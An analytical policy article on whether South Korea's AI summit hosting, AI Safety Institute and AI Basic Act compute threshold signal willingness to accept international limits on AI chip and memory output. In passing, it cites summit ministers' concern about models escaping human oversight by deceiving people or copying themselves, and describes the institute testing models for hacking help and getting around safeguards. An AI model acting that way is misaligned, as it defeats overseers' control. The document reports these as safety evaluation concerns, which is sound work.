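# South Korea's AI summit, AI Basic Act and compute threshold as evidence on whether it would accept limits on chip output

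## What would a limit on AI chip output ask of South Korea, and what counts as a sign of consent?

South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, founded an AI Safety Institute and passed the AI Basic Act, which sets safety requirements for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, together make most of the world's computer memory, including the kind that AI processors need.

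Some researchers want governments to agree to limit how many AI chips, or how much AI computing capacity, the world's factories produce each year. They worry that developers will build AI systems nobody can control, and they see chips as an ingredient that governments can count. Such a limit would affect Korean factories. None exists yet, so South Korea has not voted on one or signed one, and any guess at its answer has to rest on indirect evidence, mainly how it has handled rules for AI models. But a rule about models and a rule about factories may have little in common beyond a unit of measurement.

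### Korea's part in an AI chip

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole training run, not the number performed per second.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. At that rate, they would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the compute-based duties in Korea's AI Basic Act begin. Ten thousand H100s would need around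 four months.

The H100 is an AI accelerator, a processor built for AI work. Inside the package, a logic chip does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store the model's numbers and send them to the logic chip. If the memory is too slow, the logic chip sits idle much of the time.

Only SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron produce HBM, while Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging step that joins logic to memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

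The order of the two Korean firms is changing quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Their combined share matters more to what a limit would ask of South Korea, and it has hardly changed. The Counterpoint figures add up to 79% in each of four consecutive quarters and 83% in the next.

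The two firms had about two thirds of world revenue from DRAM, the type of working memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports this figure from the research firm TrendForce in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

Korea has a smaller role in processors and finished accelerators than in memory. Samsung also makes logic chips under contract for other companies, but TSMC dominates that business and leaves it little of the advanced AI work. Korean firms sell few accelerators of their own. A rule about "AI chips" might therefore not formally cover Korean factories but could still reduce their sales, because HBM has little use except next to a processor.

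For the same reasons, anyone designing such a rule would want South Korea to take part. Inspectors who could count only Micron's HBM would see less than a fifth of the supply by revenue. And if South Korea stayed out, its firms could keep selling memory to any accelerator maker also outside the rule.

### Three rules that use compute

The AI Basic Act's compute threshold is the mildest kind of compute rule. A developer that uses more training compute than the threshold takes on extra duties, but the threshold forbids nothing. The developer pays for the extra testing, staff and paperwork, while SK hynix and Samsung pay nothing as chipmakers. A developer that meets the duties can still buy as much hardware as it can afford.

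The ceiling on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would have to approve the work in writing before it started. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it from scratch would break the ban, even though it would use only about 3% of the compute at which the Korean duties begin.

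A ceiling on training would directly restrict developers, who could not build models above it, and governments would have to enforce it. Chipmakers would lose some sales indirectly, since a laboratory that cannot train bigger models needs fewer chips for training. They could still sell chips for running existing models, which would remain legal under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

The phrase "compute cap" causes confusion here because it can mean a limit on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier treaty draft, has as its main provision a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. A government could endorse a compute cap in that sense without promising anything about its chip factories.

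A cap on chip output would bind chipmakers and the governments that license them. The first cost would fall on chipmakers, who would lose sales, but their customers would also pay more because chips would be scarcer. It is hard to say how the cost would be split, because the market is already short of chips. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026, and Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, calls the business supply-constrained.

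Export controls restrict who may buy chips, but they don't limit how many a factory can make for other buyers.

### What the published proposals would require

Only a minority of people who want an international agreement on AI favor output caps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that two include production caps, while six include production tracking. The two with caps are the MIRI draft and a plan that Koopmanschap co-wrote.

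Scher and colleagues aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Article VI of their draft covers chip factories and mostly concerns monitoring. An international technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data center. The draft lists HBM fabrication among the steps to monitor, so inspectors would work in Korean memory plants from the start. Where tracking proved infeasible, AI chip production would stop until the body was satisfied.

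The cap itself comes last and is optional. An Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", with room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. The stated purpose is to keep any country from building enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. As worded, the limit covers AI chips but not memory stacks, so unless a later annex added memory, it would affect Korean firms by reducing their orders.

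Several other clauses might trouble a memory-making country more than the cap:

- Sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. Sales of other advanced chips to those countries would need authorization, and the draft counts anything made on a 28-nanometer process or better as advanced. That would seem to take in modern ordinary memory, a far larger business than AI parts alone.
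- Transfers of equipment for making AI chips would need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, even between members. If the equipment list covered HBM tools, a new production line in Korea could depend on a yes from both Washington and Beijing.
- Article VIII would restrict research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". Memory firms compete by being early with the next generation of HBM. Samsung was already sending customers samples of HBM4E in May 2026, three months after it began shipping HBM4. A freeze on that sequence would take away the thing the two Korean companies are best at.

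South Korea would have no vote on any of this at first, because the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes South Korea fairly well. They also concede that countries with substantial economic resources will join only if the agreement serves their interests.

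The second proposal names South Korea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the training of dangerous models by restricting the hardware. One control is a production quota. Under an international agreement, the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, among others, would each divide a share of permitted output among their own manufacturers. A chipmaker would need a license to produce above set levels and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which auditors would compare with factory output and shipping records. A firm that cheated could lose its license or its access to essential tools.

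Here too the quota covers high-performance processors, and memory bandwidth is one possible test of which chips count. Korean HBM is covered more directly by a separate register of critical components, which would also include the equipment for making it. Under the plan, Seoul would have to administer quotas for processors, which Korean firms rarely finish, and accept close tracking of the HBM they make.

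The precedents that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite differ in who bears the cost. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need, and manufacturers have to accept them. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid American farmers to grow less, which moved much of the cost to the government. OPEC members hold back oil output partly because doing so raises the price. A country that makes memory chips might tolerate a cap that came with compensation or raised prices but refuse one that resembled the drug quotas, so whether South Korea would accept a cap depends on the terms.

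Other writers differ on how Korea would join the negotiations. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would have the United States, China and every other country with advanced chipmaking negotiate the agreement together, with each signatory then binding its own hardware makers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects a deal between Washington and Beijing, "with each bringing in their respective allies", but warns that this gets harder as more states align with neither power. Korea is an American ally with chip plants in China, and Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington's restrictions burden the Korean firms whose cooperation it needs. The alliance gives the United States a good deal of influence over Korea's decision but does not guarantee its consent.

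All of these are researchers' designs. Proposals for international control of compute remain "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt chip production if they had to, because so few factories are involved, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave out commercial and sovereignty frictions, which are most of the problem for Korea.

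### Cheap talk, costly signals and a test

A government can declare its support for safe AI without giving anything up, whether or not it would accept limits on chip output. Economists and political scientists call such a statement cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome and neither gains by misleading the other, but a negotiation over who must produce less fits those conditions poorly.

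In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. They then lose something only if they later back down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops. They can't recover that money whatever they do next, and their willingness to spend it shows how much they care. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a leader who did not mean it would lose too much by bluffing.

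Fearon's examples come from grand strategy and military crises, but the same logic applies to chip agreements. A Korean president who campaigned on one would be tying hands. If the government paid to fit memory plants with production-tracking systems before any treaty required them, it would be sinking costs. Many acts do both to some degree. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies, which can influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types to Fearon's pair. One is "installment costs", which fall due over time, as with a public agency's yearly budget. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high.

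To count as a sign of consent, a policy must impose a substantial burden, and one that a government opposed to chip limits would mind more than a government willing to accept them. A strict law on AI models might be expensive for Korean software companies and still be weak evidence that South Korea would accept limits on chip output, if a government determined to protect its memory industry would have passed it just as readily.

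Each Korean act is therefore a sign of consent only to the extent that it is more likely to come from a government willing to accept a cap than from an unwilling one. Hardly any government would limit its own factories while rivals expanded, so a fair definition of a "willing" government is one that would accept a binding limit if the United States and China backed it and competing producers faced the same rule. Those producers would have to include China's CXMT, whose share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

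The question has a simple mathematical form, which follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of willingness after the act = odds before × (probability of the act if willing ÷ probability of the act if unwilling)

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Seoul is willing to accept a limit. Seoul then signs a non-binding declaration that a willing government would sign 95% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.06, which raises the estimate only to 10.5%. If Seoul instead let foreign inspectors into its HBM plants, which a willing government might do half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 10 and the estimate would rise to about 53%. These numbers are invented and nobody can measure the real ones, but rough guesses are enough to separate acts with a ratio near 1 from acts with a ratio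 near 10.

Several weak signals do not necessarily add up to a strong one. An observer can multiply the ratios for a summit, an institute and a law only if each act provides new information once the others are known. If all three came from one motive, such as a wish to be among the leading AI powers, multiplying the ratios would mostly count the same evidence three times.

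## What did the 2024 summit and the AI Safety Institute commit Seoul to?

The May 2024 summit produced five texts, none of which is legally binding. The AI Safety Institute that Seoul promised at the summit is a firmer commitment, since the government has to fund it every year, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. Neither the texts nor the institute deals with chip factories.

### Who met and who signed

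South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Britain had started the series six months earlier with a larger summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. On the first day in Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video meeting of leaders, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. On the second day, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) co-hosted an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul.

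Each text had its own signatories:

- The leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration.
- The same group agreed an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, about cooperation on the science of AI safety.
- Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the additions. China was not, as the law firm's summary in Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) points out.
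- Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and Korean governments announced. The two Korean companies were Samsung Electronics and Naver, which runs the country's biggest internet portal.
- Several of the same companies also signed a "Seoul Corporate Pledge" on the second day. It covered cooperation with AI safety institutes and ways to identify AI-generated content, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Six Korean firms took part: Samsung, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research.

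SK hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, is on neither company list.

### Compute, thresholds and stopping

None of the three government texts from the Seoul summit mentions training compute, so the compute threshold that Korea later wrote into law did not originate there. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts.

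The ministers discussed thresholds of danger. They recognized a role for governments in identifying the points at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Their examples include a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They suggested judging such risks by a model's capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuses and the setting in which people use it, along with "other relevant risk factors". Those other factors could include compute, but the ministers set no numerical thresholds.

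The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. They had not yet set a threshold, let alone agreed to a limit.

The ministers mentioned hardware once, in a paragraph about the environment that encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips" and environmentally friendly data centers. They also wanted to make "AI-related resources" easier to get for small firms, universities, researchers and individuals. They didn't define these resources, but computing power is an obvious one, and a cap on chip output would work against their goal by making it scarcer.

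In the Ministerial Statement, the ministers describe themselves as "committed" four times: to conditions that favor AI innovation, to making AI resources more available, to AI education and to advancing AI technology. In the section on safety, they affirm, recognize, acknowledge, encourage and plan, but never use that word. The only binding law they cite there, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, is older and already applied to them.

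A promise to stop does appear, but companies made it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, holds the full text. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to do roughly the following:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
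2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. In the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below them.

The fourth promise goes further than anything the governments signed, but it constrains companies little. Each company chooses its own threshold (with input from its home government "as appropriate"), measures its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the text, the commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

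The definition of frontier AI is another loophole, since it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models trail the leaders could reasonably argue that the promise to stop does not yet apply to it. Naver and Samsung were not at the front of the field in 2024, so the definition greatly reduced what signing required of them.

Under the commitments, companies' thresholds should align with international agreements that their home governments have joined. This clause could matter more in future, because if South Korea entered a treaty on dangerous AI models, Naver and Samsung would already have agreed, in effect, that their thresholds should follow it. But the commitments apply only to frontier AI models and systems. Samsung made them as an AI developer, and they don't cover its memory business.

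### Why Seoul wanted the summit

According to CSIS, the participants at Bletchley had already agreed to hold further summits every six months, with the next in South Korea. Seoul therefore gained a place in a widely watched series with fairly little effort, since it did not have to push for a new forum.

Korean officials and newspapers talked about the summit largely in terms of national standing. Yoon said in his opening speech that it would "promote AI standards and governance at the global level". On the same day, Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* said the planned institute was meant to secure leadership in the global AI race and minimize AI's possible harms. Ramage, in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, calls South Korea "an important facilitator" of international talks on AI and notes that Seoul was due to hold another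 summit, on military AI, that September. Ramage works at the Korea Economic Institute of America, a registered agent of a Korean public research body, so the praise isn't very independent, but it probably reflects how Seoul wanted others to see it.

A country with these aims has good reason to be present when others write the rules, whether it wants strict rules or weak ones. A government worried about its chip exports might be especially keen to host, because a host has some say over the agenda.

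The most visible change to the agenda in Seoul was adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety. Innovation meant supporting AI industries and using AI in fields such as manufacturing, logistics and finance. Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits, including with developing countries. The Korea Times (2024) described both goals as new since the British summit at Bletchley. CSIS reports the criticism that they diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and sees some merit in it.

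Other governments also supported widening the agenda beyond safety. Sunak and Yoon published a joint article on the same three themes before the summit, and France planned to go further, making safety only one of five topics. A government can also want more AI innovation and still accept a ceiling on the most dangerous kind of growth. But Yoon presented the wider agenda as the summit's contribution, and his government wanted to pursue safety and growth together. If this is evidence about chip limits at all, it slightly suggests that South Korea would not accept them.

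A government opposed to all limits on AI would very likely have hosted the summit too, since nothing in the texts would have stopped it from building data centers, subsidizing chip plants or training larger models. Signing was also a weak predictor of later commitments in at least one case. The United States signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 but, under a new president, declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, also declined. South Korea did sign in Paris, but that statement was also non-binding and set no limit on compute or chips. Hosting and signing are therefore very weak evidence that South Korea would accept limits on chip output, each with a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

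Hosting the summit tied Seoul's hands, in Fearon's phrase, but only on what it promised, which was to support AI safety institutes, cooperate on research and work on risk thresholds for models. The declaration carries Seoul's name, and a Korean government that later abandoned AI safety cooperation would look foolish in front of many of its closest partners. That is a reasonable argument for giving the summit more weight, but Seoul could keep all of these promises and still refuse a cap on memory output.

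The summit would have been stronger evidence if Seoul had used it to propose something that Samsung or SK hynix disliked. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, took part and, according to The Korea Times, said the company would join international efforts on AI. The summit's texts contained little that someone in his position would object to.

### What Naver and Samsung published

Both Korean signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published a framework. The two frameworks differ a good deal in ambition.

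Naver presented its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. The company named two broad risks, the "severe disempowerment of the human species" and misuse of the technology, as Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. It said it would assess its most advanced systems every three months, and again whenever a system's capacity grew more than six-fold in a short period. In the English text of the framework, Naver includes a risk scale for "loss of control" and asks whether such risks rise as systems become more advanced.

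Naver's six-fold rule is the closest the Korean companies came to promising a compute threshold. Like the threshold in the later law, it only triggers extra checks, which Naver carries out itself.

Naver now calls its 2024 safety framework a beta. In July 2026 it released a second version, which widened the focus from models to include services, such as a shopping agent, and their users (Lee 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). Naver's contents page for the new version lists a risk taxonomy, an impact assessment matrix, safety evaluation and "user communication". The change is sensible for a company that makes its money from search and shopping. But it also seems to move the framework closer to ordinary product safety, while the Seoul promise concerned severe risks from the most capable models.

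Samsung announced its framework around the time of the Paris summit, so it roughly met the deadline. Samsung's *AI Ethics* describes this as fulfilling the business pledge and does not credit the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which set the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by the evaluation group METR of what signatories published, includes Samsung's framework for on-device AI. On-device models have to be small enough to run on a phone or an appliance, so they are far less capable than the best models of their time. Samsung formally kept its promise, but the promise could hardly restrict anything it was building.

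The six Korean companies in the business pledge reported their progress on risk management plans, research and internal governance at a meeting in November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. These were again the companies' own accounts of their conduct.

Frameworks of this kind are often vague, even at the companies that lead the field. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that readers often could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. More organizations had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,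 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but joining demands little of companies when they assess their own compliance.

### The institute's founding and resources

The AI Safety Institute was the only concrete commitment Seoul made in May 2024 that required it to spend money. After the ministers' session, Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced that the institute would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* reported. Officials then visited Britain, the United States and Japan to see how they had set up their institutes. By October the officials had settled on three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

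The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its director is Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security whose term runs until November 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30.

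When the AI Safety Institute opened, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean AI companies expand abroad without obstacles. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that he also hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act. The Assembly passed the Act a month later, so the institute opened before it had a legal basis in Article 12, which allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute.

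The Korea AI Safety Institute's own pages are similarly cooperative in tone. *AISI Career* ties the institute's mission to the Seoul Declaration and lists policy leadership, experiments on AI safety and research into new risks. *AISI Leadership* describes the institute as a "trusted sherpa" that helps people adopt AI with confidence. The description suits an agency that wants AI development to continue safely.

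The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, after his attempt to impose martial law, and the rival Democratic Party won the presidency that June. The new government kept the institute, which is modest evidence that support for AI safety work in Seoul doesn't depend on one president or party.

The institute is small, however. In September 2026 the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, published figures from MSIT and the institute, which 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compared with those of other countries:

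| Country | Staff | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 this year | more than 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200, of whom more than 100 are technical | about 121.6 billion |

The Korean staff figure counts only technical evaluators, while the British total covers the whole institute. Lee also wants more money for the Korean institute, so his office had a reason to choose unflattering comparisons. Even so, Britain's technical staff outnumber Korea's technical evaluators by more than sixteen to one.

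The Korean evaluators work with five GPU servers, two of which the institute rents from a private cloud company. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly.

The institute's budget is an installment cost in Quek's sense, which makes it a stronger signal than a declaration. But 8.9 billion won is only about $6 million. Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM sales implies that the company takes in that much in under two hours. A government could easily spend it on AI safety and still refuse to give up any noticeable part of its memory exports.

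*AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports budget figures that another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, obtained from MSIT. The ministry's draft budget for 2027 allots 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. Safety spending would rise by 36% over 2026, while spending on performance and infrastructure would rise by 116%.

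One item in the draft, 3.85 trillion won for more GPU servers, is about 140 times the whole safety budget. It also makes the government a chip buyer, so a cap on output would raise the cost of its expansion plan or slow it down, besides any loss to Samsung and SK hynix.

Lee Ju-hee criticized the imbalance at a parliamentary audit on 6 October. The ministry is to announce AI safety measures in December 2026, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Both lawmakers belong to the governing party, so at least some of the pressure for a stronger safety policy comes from within that party.

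### What the institute can do to a developer

The institute has built a short but real record of testing, which its director, Kim Myung-joo, described shortly before its second anniversary in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. It has assessed models from the government's project to build Korean foundation models. It also took part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI systems into use, and worked with a research body in Singapore on testing AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

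Evaluators test whether a model can help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or get around its developer's safeguards. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, visited the institute and reported tests of both Korean and foreign models, including tests of autonomous behavior by agents. Kim wants evaluators to watch an agent's whole task in a simulated environment. A cyberattack test, for example, would follow the agent as it finds a weakness, gains access and reaches its target. This takes far more computing than a list of fixed questions, so five servers are a serious constraint.

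The institute can't require companies to give it models to test. Kim named access as its main unsolved problem, since companies don't grant it just because evaluators want it. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and law. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain's much larger institute also lacks the legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill. The lack of this power therefore doesn't suggest that South Korea is unusually lenient with developers. But Seoul may find goodwill harder to obtain because it has fewer evaluators to offer.

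The institute also cannot block a release. Kim said explicitly that it neither licenses nor halts products. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous feature. He expects evaluations to matter more as governments consider whether to control particular models, but the institute still would not make those decisions.

Lee Jeong-heon argues that the institute cannot easily recruit specialists or evaluate with full independence because it belongs to ETRI. He wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act and give the institute control over its own budget and appointments.

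The institute's plans for the next year or so stay close to this supporting role. It has asked the government for a shared test facility for Korean companies, cut off from outside networks. It hopes to open a portal early in 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. It is also trying to align its methods with those of other countries so that foreign authorities will accept Korean test results. Kim says that domestic evaluation should not add to companies' burden. Even a government firmly opposed to limits on AI could support all of these plans, because they make Korean AI products easier to trust and export.

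Establishing a legal right to test foreign models before release would show more willingness to make sacrifices for AI safety than the present institute requires. Seoul would have to impose the testing on American companies, probably over their objections, and risk a dispute with Washington. The right would still concern models, though, rather than chip output.

The institute has no role in hardware. Its three divisions deal with policy, model evaluation and safety technology. The production tracking that Scher and colleagues propose would require factory auditors with a legal right to enter the plants. The institute has no such auditors or right of entry, and its evaluators don't need access to chip factories for their current work.

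## What does the AI Basic Act require above its compute threshold?

The summit produced only promises, but the AI Basic Act put binding duties on AI companies. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024), and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of certain very large AI systems to manage those systems' risks and report to the government on how they did so.

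The compute threshold is a small part of the law. The Act has 46 articles, according to the official English article list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Seventeen are in the chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry, and one, Article 32, deals with the safety of very large systems.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the Act regulates companies along three tracks. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Companies that offer high-impact AI, which the Act defines by its use in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must write risk plans, explain results and keep a human in charge. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-impact even if it took little computing to train. The third track, Article 32, covers systems commonly called high-performance AI. The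 developer of a system that is both high-performance and high-impact has both sets of duties.

### From the Act down to the guidelines

Article 32 of the Act leaves the compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, to a presidential decree and the methods of compliance to a notice from the science minister. Below the notice are non-binding guidelines with examples and forms, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts' account of the first drafts.

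The president signed the enforcement decree, No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). MLex reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the government had decided to keep the decree largely as drafted. Because the compute threshold is in a decree, the government can raise or lower it without a vote in the National Assembly.

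It may do so fairly soon. In March 2026 MSIT set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organizations to improve the Act. The group is considering whether cumulative training compute is still a suitable criterion, according to BSA (2026), a trade association that takes part in the group and represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI.

The minister's notice was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect. BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until the working group had finished. The finer details of Article 32 (how to count compute, when to report an accident) could therefore still change.

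### Article 32 step by step

A developer whose system is covered has to do the following, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, sets out:

1. Find, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, from development to operation.
2. Set up a way of monitoring accidents and responding to them.
3. Submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

Article 32 requires a developer to reduce risks in the first step but doesn't specify how low they must be, so the developer largely judges for itself when it has done enough. The Act made the paperwork around Naver's and Samsung's summit commitments mandatory but left out their promise to stop, so in that respect it requires less than they promised.

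The draft notice is strictest about the second step. A company would have to send the ministry a first report within 24 hours of learning of an accident, a report on its initial response within seven days, and a final report within 15 days. The final report would cover the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a repeat. An earlier draft, from September 2025, allowed seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts.

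The new deadline is short by international standards. The table uses figures from BSA for South Korea, the EU and California, and from 김 for New York.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| South Korea, draft notice | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours |
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
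| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 days if someone may have died, or 2 days for widespread or critical infrastructure harm |

BSA objects to the 24-hour deadline and to the vague definition of an accident. If MSIT keeps the deadline anyway, that would be a small sign that it will burden large foreign companies for the sake of safety, although meeting the deadline would take staff time rather than reduce sales.

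For the third step, the September 2025 draft required developers to submit their first results within three months and then yearly, and to report a major change or a new risk within one month. Article 32 requires them to submit results but does not make release depend on the minister's approval, so a developer can sell a model while the ministry is still reading the results.

### The three conditions

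The decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them before Article 32 applies:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It may have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Summaries often leave out the second and third conditions. BSA lists all three but then writes that any AI trained above 10²⁶ FLOP "will be considered in-scope", which cannot be right if the other two conditions have any effect.

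Suppose a game company uses the newest methods and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a system that generates scenery for its games. At the rates given earlier, the training would take ten thousand H100s about six months. The system meets the first condition, exceeding the compute threshold by 50%, and it meets the second because its technology is new. But it produces only trees, streets and weather, so it is hard to see how it could endanger many people's lives or rights. It therefore doesn't meet the third condition, and the company has no duties under Article 32.

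The second condition differs in that a model can stop meeting it over time. A general-purpose model that met it in one year may fail it two years later because newer models have overtaken it, even though its training compute hasn't changed and people may still be using it. The decree gives the ministry considerable discretion over such cases. It is harder to say which real models meet all three conditions.

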